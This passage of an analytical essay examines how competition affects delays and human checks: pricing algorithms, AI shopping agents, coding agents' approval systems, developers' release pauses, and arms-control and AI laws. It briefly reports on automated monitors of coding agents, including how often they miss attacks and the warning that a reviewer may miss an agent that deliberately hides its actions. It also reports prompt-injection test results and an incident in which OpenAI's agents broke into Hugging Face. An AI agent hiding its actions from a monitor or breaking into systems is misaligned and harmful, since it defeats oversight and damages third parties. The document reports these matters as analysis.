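| E | Just after midnight on Sundays | 33% higher |

The fast retailers were apparently watching the slow ones' prices. In the three days after D changed a product's price, A changed its own price for that product 13% more often than usual, and B 34% more often.

Such fast rivals may not force everyone's prices down, as an example in Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* helps to explain. Suppose a fast retailer's software always undercuts a slow rival by $3. If the slow retailer cuts its price from $15 to $14, the fast one drops from $12 to $11 almost at once, so the slow retailer wins few new customers. It may do better to charge more and keep the customers who prefer it anyway.

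Brown and MacKay show this with two firms that have no costs. Each sells a quantity equal to 1, minus its own price, plus its rival's price.

| | Slow firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's price | Fast firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally fast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One changes prices twice as often | 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| One responds instantly | 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.56 |

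The slow firm loses customers to its rival but still earns more than it would by matching the rival's speed. If both firms were fast, one of them would pay up to 8% of its profits to become slow again. This differs from both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, because each firm gains when their speeds differ. But the difference in speed also raises prices for customers. Brown and MacKay estimate that pricing algorithms raised average prices at the five retailers by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with a market where everyone set prices at the same time.

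The five retailers in the study were all still among the largest, so it can't show how many slow sellers had already failed. Four of them also had many physical shops. Brown and MacKay found that delivery costs explained little of the price gap, but D and E may have had more loyal customers. The slow firm may eventually want to automate too. If both firms use software that responds to the other's prices, in the model each can charge 1.5 and earn 1.5, more than the slow firm's 1.13.

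Changing prices weekly gives someone time to notice a mistake, though it isn't necessarily a safety check. Brown and MacKay describe two booksellers on Amazon whose software set prices for the same book. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, while the other charged 1.270589 times the first one's. Each round raised the price by about 27%, and the price eventually reached nearly $24 million. If the book had started at $50, it would have passed $1,000 after 13 rounds and $24 million after about 55. Requiring a person to approve any price above $1,000 would have stopped this without delaying ordinary price changes.

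### When the buyer is a machine too

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market where AI agents shopped for customers. Buying agents looked for restaurants or building contractors, and selling agents answered their questions and made offers. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

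The buying agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. That advantage was smallest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Even at those rates, a business that fell from first to last because it checked its offers would win about 13 of every 100 orders instead of 60.

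A business's position in the search results made little difference to the leading models, but they often accepted an offer without waiting to compare it with others. Shoppers in the allergy study could see a slow retailer's price whenever they looked, whereas the models often paid before a slow seller had made an offer.

The experiment used invented customers and businesses, and the agents couldn't learn from earlier purchases. The models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Taking the first offer is sensible if all the offers are equally good, but customers' total benefit fell when their agents had 100 search results to consider instead of three. It fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that accepting early offers was part of the reason.

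This pressure on sellers may be easier to remove than the race between trading firms. A buying agent could wait one minute for offers and then choose the best. A marketplace could do the same for everybody by holding all offers and releasing them together, much like a batch auction. A restaurant owner could then spend 40 seconds checking an offer without losing out to faster sellers. Buyers also have a reason to want this, since the best offer may arrive last.

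### From approving every step to watching

Programmers were among the first to give AI agents real work, so they provide the best data on whether people keep approving what agents do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

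Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in, as some armed forces do with automated weapons. But the figures don't show how much any one person changed. They cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start.

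OpenAI replaced most approvals in its own programming agent, Codex, with a second AI agent that reviews risky actions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions:

- 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where the agent can do little damage, and need no approval.
- The second agent reviews the other 720 and approves 713.
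- It refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue in four cases and stops to ask the user in three.

Without the second agent, Codex would have stopped 720 times. If each answer took the user ten seconds, the stops would have added two hours, compared with 30 seconds for three stops. The real delay could be much longer, because an agent that asks a question at midnight may have to wait until morning.

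### Were people checking?

Approvals take a lot of time and seem to have caught few mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action. Most of those actions were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. They rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they paid more attention to larger decisions.

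Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a programming session, it replaced one request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering at least 50 requests.

Testers caught only six dangerous commands that the automated check missed. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, so requiring human approval for every action would have added a lot of waiting for very little extra safety. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage, but a person protecting valuable code would have to catch far more than they did to justify reviewing hundreds of routine commands.

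In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team customers, though it still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. In an earlier adversarial test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the check missed 7% of attacks even after Anthropic had improved it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewer may not catch an agent that deliberately hides what it is doing.

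Users' dislike of interruptions, more than competition, seems to explain most of the move away from step-by-step approval. Many users had loosened the rules before Anthropic or OpenAI changed its product. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of sessions began with the checks off. OpenAI found similar behaviour among its own staff, some of whom had allowed every command that began with "python".

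Earned trust probably contributed too, because Claude Code had improved. Its success rate on the hardest tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times people stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session.

Competition matters more to the companies that employ programmers or sell the agents. Anthropic reports that business users of the automated check complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a program). If the whole increase came from fewer interruptions, a firm that approved every action would need five programmers to match four at its rival. But the teams that adopted the check may already have been more productive, and more changes don't always make a better product.

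Anthropic and OpenAI also compete on the safety of their checks. Anthropic paid an outside company to test both products against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page or file to take over an agent. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models using the automated check, while about 42 of 720 succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewer. OpenAI released a newer version of its reviewer before Anthropic published the results. Both companies evidently think customers will pay for a check as long as it doesn't make them wait.

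*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how independent an agent is, whatever its abilities. The data support this, since the same model can run with every action approved, with an automated reviewer or with no checks. Deliberate delays are most likely to last if they are rare and kept for plans and for actions that are hard to undo.

### Waiting before a release

AI developers also delay new models to test them and build safeguards. These delays can last months, and a rival may release a similar model in the meantime. Customers have little reason to choose the company that waited, because they often can't tell how well it tested its model, and many of the people the model could harm aren't customers.

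OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets out the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping to make biological weapons. If a competitor doesn't wait and releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm what the competitor has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon afterwards.

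The clause has a reasonable purpose. If a dangerous model is already available to everyone, withholding a second one may protect nobody. The required announcement of the change also warns governments and other companies that restraint is breaking down.

The least careful developer can lead others to lower their standards. If one company has ten safeguards on its model and a rival has four, the first could cut its number to five and still meet the condition of being more protective than the least careful developer. If a third developer then released a model with two, three would be enough. Each company might also call its own contribution to the risk too small to matter. But if five companies each accepted an extra 1% chance of disaster a year, the combined chance would be almost 5%.

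The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, which let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the American government to regulate. It did not promise to stay more protective than the rival, a promise OpenAI later made.

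In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training, even if competitors did not, whenever its safeguards fell short. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that such commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was significant. This resembles the game-theoretic finding that a leader can slow down more easily than a company in a close race, but it also gives every company that thinks it is behind a reason to keep going.

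The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months for GPT-4 to a few days for some later models. *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, in The Decoder, also mentions such reports. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. Shorter tests aren't necessarily worse, since software can now run in an hour what once took a team a week, but some dangers appear only when an expert has time to try an idea, see it fail and try another. Outsiders would need to know how many serious problems the tests found and how many they missed to judge whether OpenAI was being efficient or hasty.

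### Models held back in 2026

In 2026 both companies also chose to wait, at least for a while.

| What the company delayed | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of a model in the class of Claude Mythos Preview | About two months | Selected organisations used the model to secure their software |
| OpenAI: some of its model development | Two weeks | Other development |
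| Both: release of their most powerful internal models, as Axios reported | Still undecided | Use inside the companies |

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. If Anthropic's rivals were on that trend, a two-month wait used up less than a third of its lead in this area. A company only one month ahead would have found the same wait much harder to accept.

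OpenAI's pause in the summer was a stronger test because it affected development as well as release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had judged an unreleased model, Astra, to be a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing at that point. In July, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, although the break-in had made the work more urgent.

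This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns, so a written rule can cause a real delay even in a close race. But eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* stresses that the slowdown was targeted. OpenAI remains one of the leading developers, and a later version of Astra is now its strongest public model. Two weeks is too short to show whether OpenAI could have survived a six-month pause.

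*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside a company doesn't make it safe.

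A company that withholds a model loses sales while it waits, but it can still use the model to write code and develop the next one, so only a pause like OpenAI's delays development. Hidden progress on withheld models also makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain.

### What makes waiting pay?

Kulveit and colleagues forecast that competition will push people out of decisions. This partly happened with programmers' approvals, which many users stopped giving when the approvals interrupted their work. But the companies replaced them with other checks, and several forces can make a check worth the delay.

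Liability is the most direct of these forces. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$800 after its website's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The ruling gives companies a small reason to check their chatbots' answers. If a human review cost C$2 per answer, it would pay for itself only if it prevented such an award at least once in every 400 answers.

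AI developers may stand to lose much larger sums. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable. If California wins, a company's decision to skip a test could become evidence against it, and a record of waiting for test results could help its defence.

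Suppose a pause costs a developer $100 million in lost sales and reduces its chance of having to pay $5 billion in damages. The pause is worthwhile if it cuts that chance by more than two percentage points. If the payment wouldn't come for five years and the company discounts future money at 10% a year, the pause must cut the chance by more than about 3.2 points. A company that expects to win the whole market before then, or that couldn't pay $5 billion anyway, has less reason to wait.

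Insurance can strengthen or weaken this pressure. An insurer that charges less to companies with good checks rewards them every year, even when there is no disaster, while one that charges everyone the same removes much of the reason to be careful. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies. Companies without cover bear the losses themselves, so they have more reason to check, provided they can afford to pay for a mistake.

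*Who Can Say No?* argues that regulated customers might insist on human approval. Anthropic moved more slowly with large organisations, giving their administrators time to review the automated check before it became the default. But Garner Health, a healthcare company, turned the check on for all 550 of its employees. Such a customer may care more about having a check it can explain than about having a person do it.

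Concern for reputation discourages haste most when outsiders can see both the mistake and who made it. A company whose software agent deletes a customer's files will soon lose that customer, but a rushed safety test may never come to light. Holding back a powerful model can attract customers by showing how capable the developer's technology is. This reduces the business lost to a short delay, but it may do little during a long one if a rival starts selling an equally capable model.

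A company that already uses a safeguard can also gain by asking the government to require it of everyone. While slowing its own development, OpenAI called on California to require developers to monitor their most advanced models during training and testing, according to its *Pacing our model development*. Such a law would cost OpenAI less if it was already monitoring its models, and would stop rivals from gaining time by skipping this step.

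## Can treaties and laws impose delays that no one would keep alone?

A treaty or law can remove the disadvantage of waiting by making rivals wait too. The delay will last only if it covers every rival that matters, others can detect a breach, and no one has an easy substitute for whatever the rule slows down. Leaving the agreement must also take long enough for the others to respond.

Suppose a country needs 30 days to prepare an attack in breach of an agreement, and its neighbour needs 20 days to get ready once it notices. If the neighbour notices after five days, it will be ready five days before the attack. If it notices after 15 days, it will be ready five days too late. In repeated games, too, the threat of punishment works only if rivals notice cheating soon enough.

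American merger law meets these conditions easily. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it. The rule also covers foreign buyers, and a company can hardly hide that it has bought a competitor. Closing early can bring a fine of more than $50,000 a day. The rule has lasted half a century, although almost any buyer would rather finish sooner.

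### Why a delay in software is hard to check

Suppose two navies agree that their armed drones will wait 30 seconds for a person's approval before firing. The wait may be a single number in a settings file. An engineer could change it from 30 to 0 and update a thousand drones within minutes, long before the other navy could respond.

A drone that waits also looks the same as one that doesn't. An observer learns little even from seeing it fire, because a 30-second gap between finding a target and shooting could come from a person's judgment, a slow radio link or a programmed pause with nobody watching. A navy could also keep the wait during exercises and remove it in wartime. Even a navy that always keeps the wait has reason to refuse inspection, since an enemy who read the drone's code might learn how to fool it.

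Tamper-evident logs are one proposed way to check compliance with a treaty. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that states record what the operator saw and ordered in each attack. A treaty organisation would hold a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. If each record also contains the previous one's fingerprint, nobody can rewrite an old entry without changing every later fingerprint. Inspectors could ask for the record of a disputed attack and check it against the stored fingerprint.

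A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed a record since its deposit, but not that the record was true or that every attack was recorded. A state could use drones that keep no log, or have software enter an officer's approval automatically. Logs also reveal a breach only after the attack, so they are more useful for settling disputes between states that expect to keep dealing with each other than for stopping a decisive first strike.

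Inspectors could instead compare a drone's software with an approved version. But if replacing the software takes ten minutes and inspectors come once a month, a clean inspection is weak evidence of what the drone runs between visits. Chips that run only approved software would make cheating slower, because a state would have to replace the chips or defeat the restriction. Both sides would then have to trust that the chips had no hidden way around it.

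### Limiting what others can see

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) discusses limits on a weapon's physical features or visible behaviour as alternatives to limits on its software. For example, a drone boat that carries four missiles has to return for more after firing them, however badly its software behaves, and a person can then decide whether to reload it.

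Distance can also create a delay. If two countries keep armed drones out of a strip 100 kilometres wide, each has at least as much warning time as a weapon takes to cross the strip.

| Weapon | Assumed speed | Time to cross 100 kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| Drone boat | 15 metres a second | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| Propeller-driven drone | 50 metres a second | 33 minutes |
| Cruise missile | 250 metres a second | Under 7 minutes |
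| Short-range ballistic missile | 2,000 metres a second | 50 seconds |

Nobody can cancel this delay with a software update, and radar can show when a boat or drone enters the strip. But the strip is little use against fast missiles, or where rivals already face each other at close range, as in Korea. Such limits also restrict carefully supervised drones as much as recklessly operated ones, which a country that trusts its own software will see as a disadvantage.

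### Forty-two days' notice

During the Cold War, NATO worried that the Soviet Union could disguise preparations for an invasion as a military exercise. In September 1986, 35 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly every European country, adopted the Stockholm Document, which required advance notice of large exercises in Europe. The main thresholds for ground forces were as follows.

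| Size of the exercise | What the state had to do |
|---|---|
| At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Give 42 days' notice |
| At least 17,000 troops | Also invite foreign observers |
| More than 40,000 troops | Also list it by 15 November of the year before |
| More than 75,000 troops | Also announce it by 15 November two years before |

A state that suspected a breach could demand an inspection. The host had to let the inspectors in within 36 hours, but it didn't have to accept more than three inspections a year. An American team carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

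Inspectors could count soldiers and tanks, and an army can't assemble 75,000 troops as quickly as an engineer can change a setting. The rule didn't physically stop anyone from moving early, but because ordinary exercises were announced in advance, a large unannounced movement served as a warning.

The Stockholm Document exempted exercises that came as a surprise to the troops taking part from its requirement of 42 days' notice, so that armies could test their readiness. The Vienna Document, which replaced it in 1990, kept both the notice period and the exemption. On 26 February 2014, the day before armed men seized Crimea's parliament, President Putin ordered a surprise exercise involving about 150,000 troops.

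In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation of the Russian forces near its border. Russia didn't give one, and invaded later that month. By then, satellite images had shown the build-up for months and American officials had warned of an attack. Other countries could see the breach and had time to respond, but nothing they did or threatened stopped Russia.

### Missiles that arrived too soon

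In 1983 the United States began placing Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. Soviet SS-20 missiles could reach Western European capitals almost as quickly. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 removed both by banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads.

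The two countries counted missiles and launchers. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited bases at short notice. Because the ban was total, a single missile at a base was a breach, and nobody had to check totals against a quota.

The treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, a long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled the SS-20's. American inspectors therefore stayed at the gates of the factory in Votkinsk that assembled the SS-25 and checked what left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

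The right to inspect ended in 2001 under the treaty's terms. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile's range was less than 500 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch container, but American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at it. Agreements on software delays would much more often involve limits that inspectors couldn't check by looking.

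The treaty also didn't cover China. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. The treaty had always allowed missiles on ships and aircraft, which could substitute for the banned ones but are more expensive to keep ready.

The United States gave the required six months' notice and left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. But building a force takes longer than testing a missile, and the US Army first sent its new launcher for such missiles abroad in April 2024, to the Philippines. In August 2025 Russia said it no longer felt bound by its promise not to deploy such missiles first.

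The treaty kept these missiles out of Europe for most of three decades and gave leaders on both sides more time to decide, without setting any rule about how long they had to think. De-alerting missiles is much harder to inspect than their removal, because it leaves them in place.

### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took almost 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. The next year the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct teletype link, known as the hotline. It sped up messages so that leaders would have time to wait for an answer before acting.

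The hotline agreement didn't limit weapons, so neither side had to count the other's. Operators sent test messages over the link every hour. During the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Washington and Moscow exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate.

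The line has survived for more than 60 years, through several changes of technology. It is cheap, weakens neither country and makes neither wait. But it works only if both sides want to talk. In November 2024 a Kremlin spokesman said the two countries weren't using their secure presidential line. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Even when leaders are willing to talk, a phone call is too slow to stop drones that return fire every five seconds.

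### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, any one of which can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement, without settling whether it would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states saw the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

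*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the expert group's December draft, said states should limit how long a weapon may operate on its own and how many attacks it may make. For example, if a drone were permitted two hours and three attacks, someone would have to decide again before it exceeded either limit. The draft also said states should be able to deactivate weapons "in a timely manner", or make them destroy or disable themselves. It set no minimum time for a person to consider an attack.

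The International Committee of the Red Cross supported a later version as a basis for a treaty but wanted it to go further. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. It also proposed restoring a limit from earlier drafts, under which autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Permission to attack a bus goes out of date much sooner than permission to attack a tank, which remains a military target. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the afternoon, so a person needs to check again.

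The expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours of the last day revising it. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that the diplomats removed a requirement for people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack, as well as language requiring weapons to be predictable and reliable. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed meeting, and neither government answered its questions.

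The report's definition of an autonomous weapon would also make inspection difficult, because inspectors couldn't count these weapons as they counted missiles at Votkinsk. The definition covers any combination of weapons and technology "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator. In a network, one sensor might find a target, a computer elsewhere might confirm it, and the nearest weapon might fire. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the combination can change with the circumstances, so people may not know in advance which parts will form the weapon.

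The convention's review conference in November was supposed to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this task was weakened during the week.

| When | What the text would have countries do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
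| About 2:00 on Saturday morning | Negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday morning | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, but other accounts of the result agree with Løvold's. Countries now have until 2028 to work out a possible agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) adds that the agreement's rules could be binding or optional. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, while campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking a stronger one.

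Every party has a veto, so these talks can produce a rule that covers all the main rivals only if the most reluctant one accepts it. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could be stricter, but it might bind only countries that had never planned to build such weapons. Neither the December draft nor November's decision would have specified how long an army must wait before firing.

### Promises, and rules for drones that meet

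The United States prefers voluntary commitments. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states had endorsed by late 2024, though China and Russia had not. The declaration calls for legal reviews, testing, trained operators and the ability to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. It doesn't require inspections or waiting times. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed left this out. Presidents Biden and Xi separately affirmed the need for such control in 2024.

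In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement that would be easier to observe, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed that agreement in 1972 after dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, required signals for certain manoeuvres and set up yearly meetings where naval officers could raise complaints. Neither navy had to give up a ship or reveal how its weapons worked.

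An agreement on autonomous incidents could set similar rules for drones. If two drone boats approach head-on at 15 metres a second each, and both have to signal and turn away when they are two kilometres apart, they do so 67 seconds before they would meet. Both navies can see on radar whether the other's boat turned, without inspecting its software. Each has a reason to obey because it doesn't want to lose a boat or start a war by accident.

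In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. People were flying the drone by remote control, and Washington had time to choose a diplomatic protest. To preserve that time, rules for autonomous drones would have to stop them from answering a collision with gunfire. Horowitz and Scharre recognise that states may not want to reveal how their systems would react, since an enemy could exploit this. A rule about keeping a certain distance reveals much less than a rule about when a drone will shoot.

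### Two people to confirm a face

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has some of the most detailed rules on human review in civilian law, though it doesn't apply to military systems. The rules cover "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or judging whether somebody should get a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, overrule their results and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign human review to people with the training and authority to do it.

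For most high-risk systems, the Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision or set a minimum time for reviewing it. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, which is recognising people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Suppose a camera scans 50,000 people at a stadium event and wrongly matches one in 10,000, producing five false matches. If one reviewer misses 10% of these errors, a false match gets through once every two events on average. With two reviewers working independently, that falls to once every 20 events. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and copies it, the second review adds delay without catching any more errors.

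The Act's introductory text says that the double check should not cause unnecessary delays, and that an automatic log of both confirmations may be enough to show that it took place. Such a log could also show that the two reviewers spent three seconds each on a match. If national or EU lawmakers consider the double check disproportionate, they can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

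The rules on human oversight were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission had argued that technical standards weren't ready and presented the change as part of a plan to make Europe more competitive. A law can protect careful companies from faster domestic rivals, but lawmakers may still worry about foreign companies that move faster.

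### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

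None of these steps requires a company to wait before it trains or releases a model. An audit could cause a delay, but only if the company had to fix the problems the auditor found before going ahead. The standards due in January could include that requirement.

A waiting period before release could work like the one for mergers. Developers would notify the government of a powerful new model and wait 30 days while officials or auditors examined it. Everyone can see when a company starts selling a model, so breaches would be obvious. But a rule that covered only sales wouldn't delay use inside the company, which is much harder to detect. The accord also doesn't cover any Chinese developers.

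### Do these rules help those who stay out?

A treaty that binds careful countries and leaves out aggressive ones may only weaken the careful ones, which can lead them to leave. Russia never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In 2025, after three years of full-scale war in Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which had been members for years, announced that they were leaving. The danger from Russia seemed to have grown, and they wanted the option of using mines against an invasion.

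A treaty can avoid this by taking effect only when named rivals have joined, but then any one of them can block it by not joining. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs 44 particular countries to ratify it, and three decades later it is still not in force.

Civilian laws can bind outsiders more easily than military treaties can, because a country can make foreign companies follow its rules if they want its customers, while armies have no customers to lose. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the European Union, and in some cases to companies abroad when people in the EU use their systems' results. This protects European companies at home, but not when they compete for customers in Asia or America. Britain's tax on share purchases also applies to foreign buyers.

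Within a market, the worry is that rules favor large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. Suppose a system for human oversight costs €500,000 a year to run. A company that makes 50 million decisions a year pays one cent per decision, while one that makes 500,000 pays €1. The AI Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly or public authorities use them. An established company can therefore keep selling its old system without the new checks, while a new competitor needs them from the first day.

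Lawmakers can reduce both advantages. They could end the exemption after a few years, as the Act does for public authorities, and let small companies share reviewers. If a review service charged five cents a case, the smaller company would pay €25,000 a year instead of €500,000. A simple waiting period is also fairer than a list of documents and procedures, because a one-hour wait is the same for small and large companies. Waiting can still hurt a small company more if the company has less money to cover its expenses in the meantime, so a 30-day wait before releasing a model might need to apply only to developers of the most powerful models.
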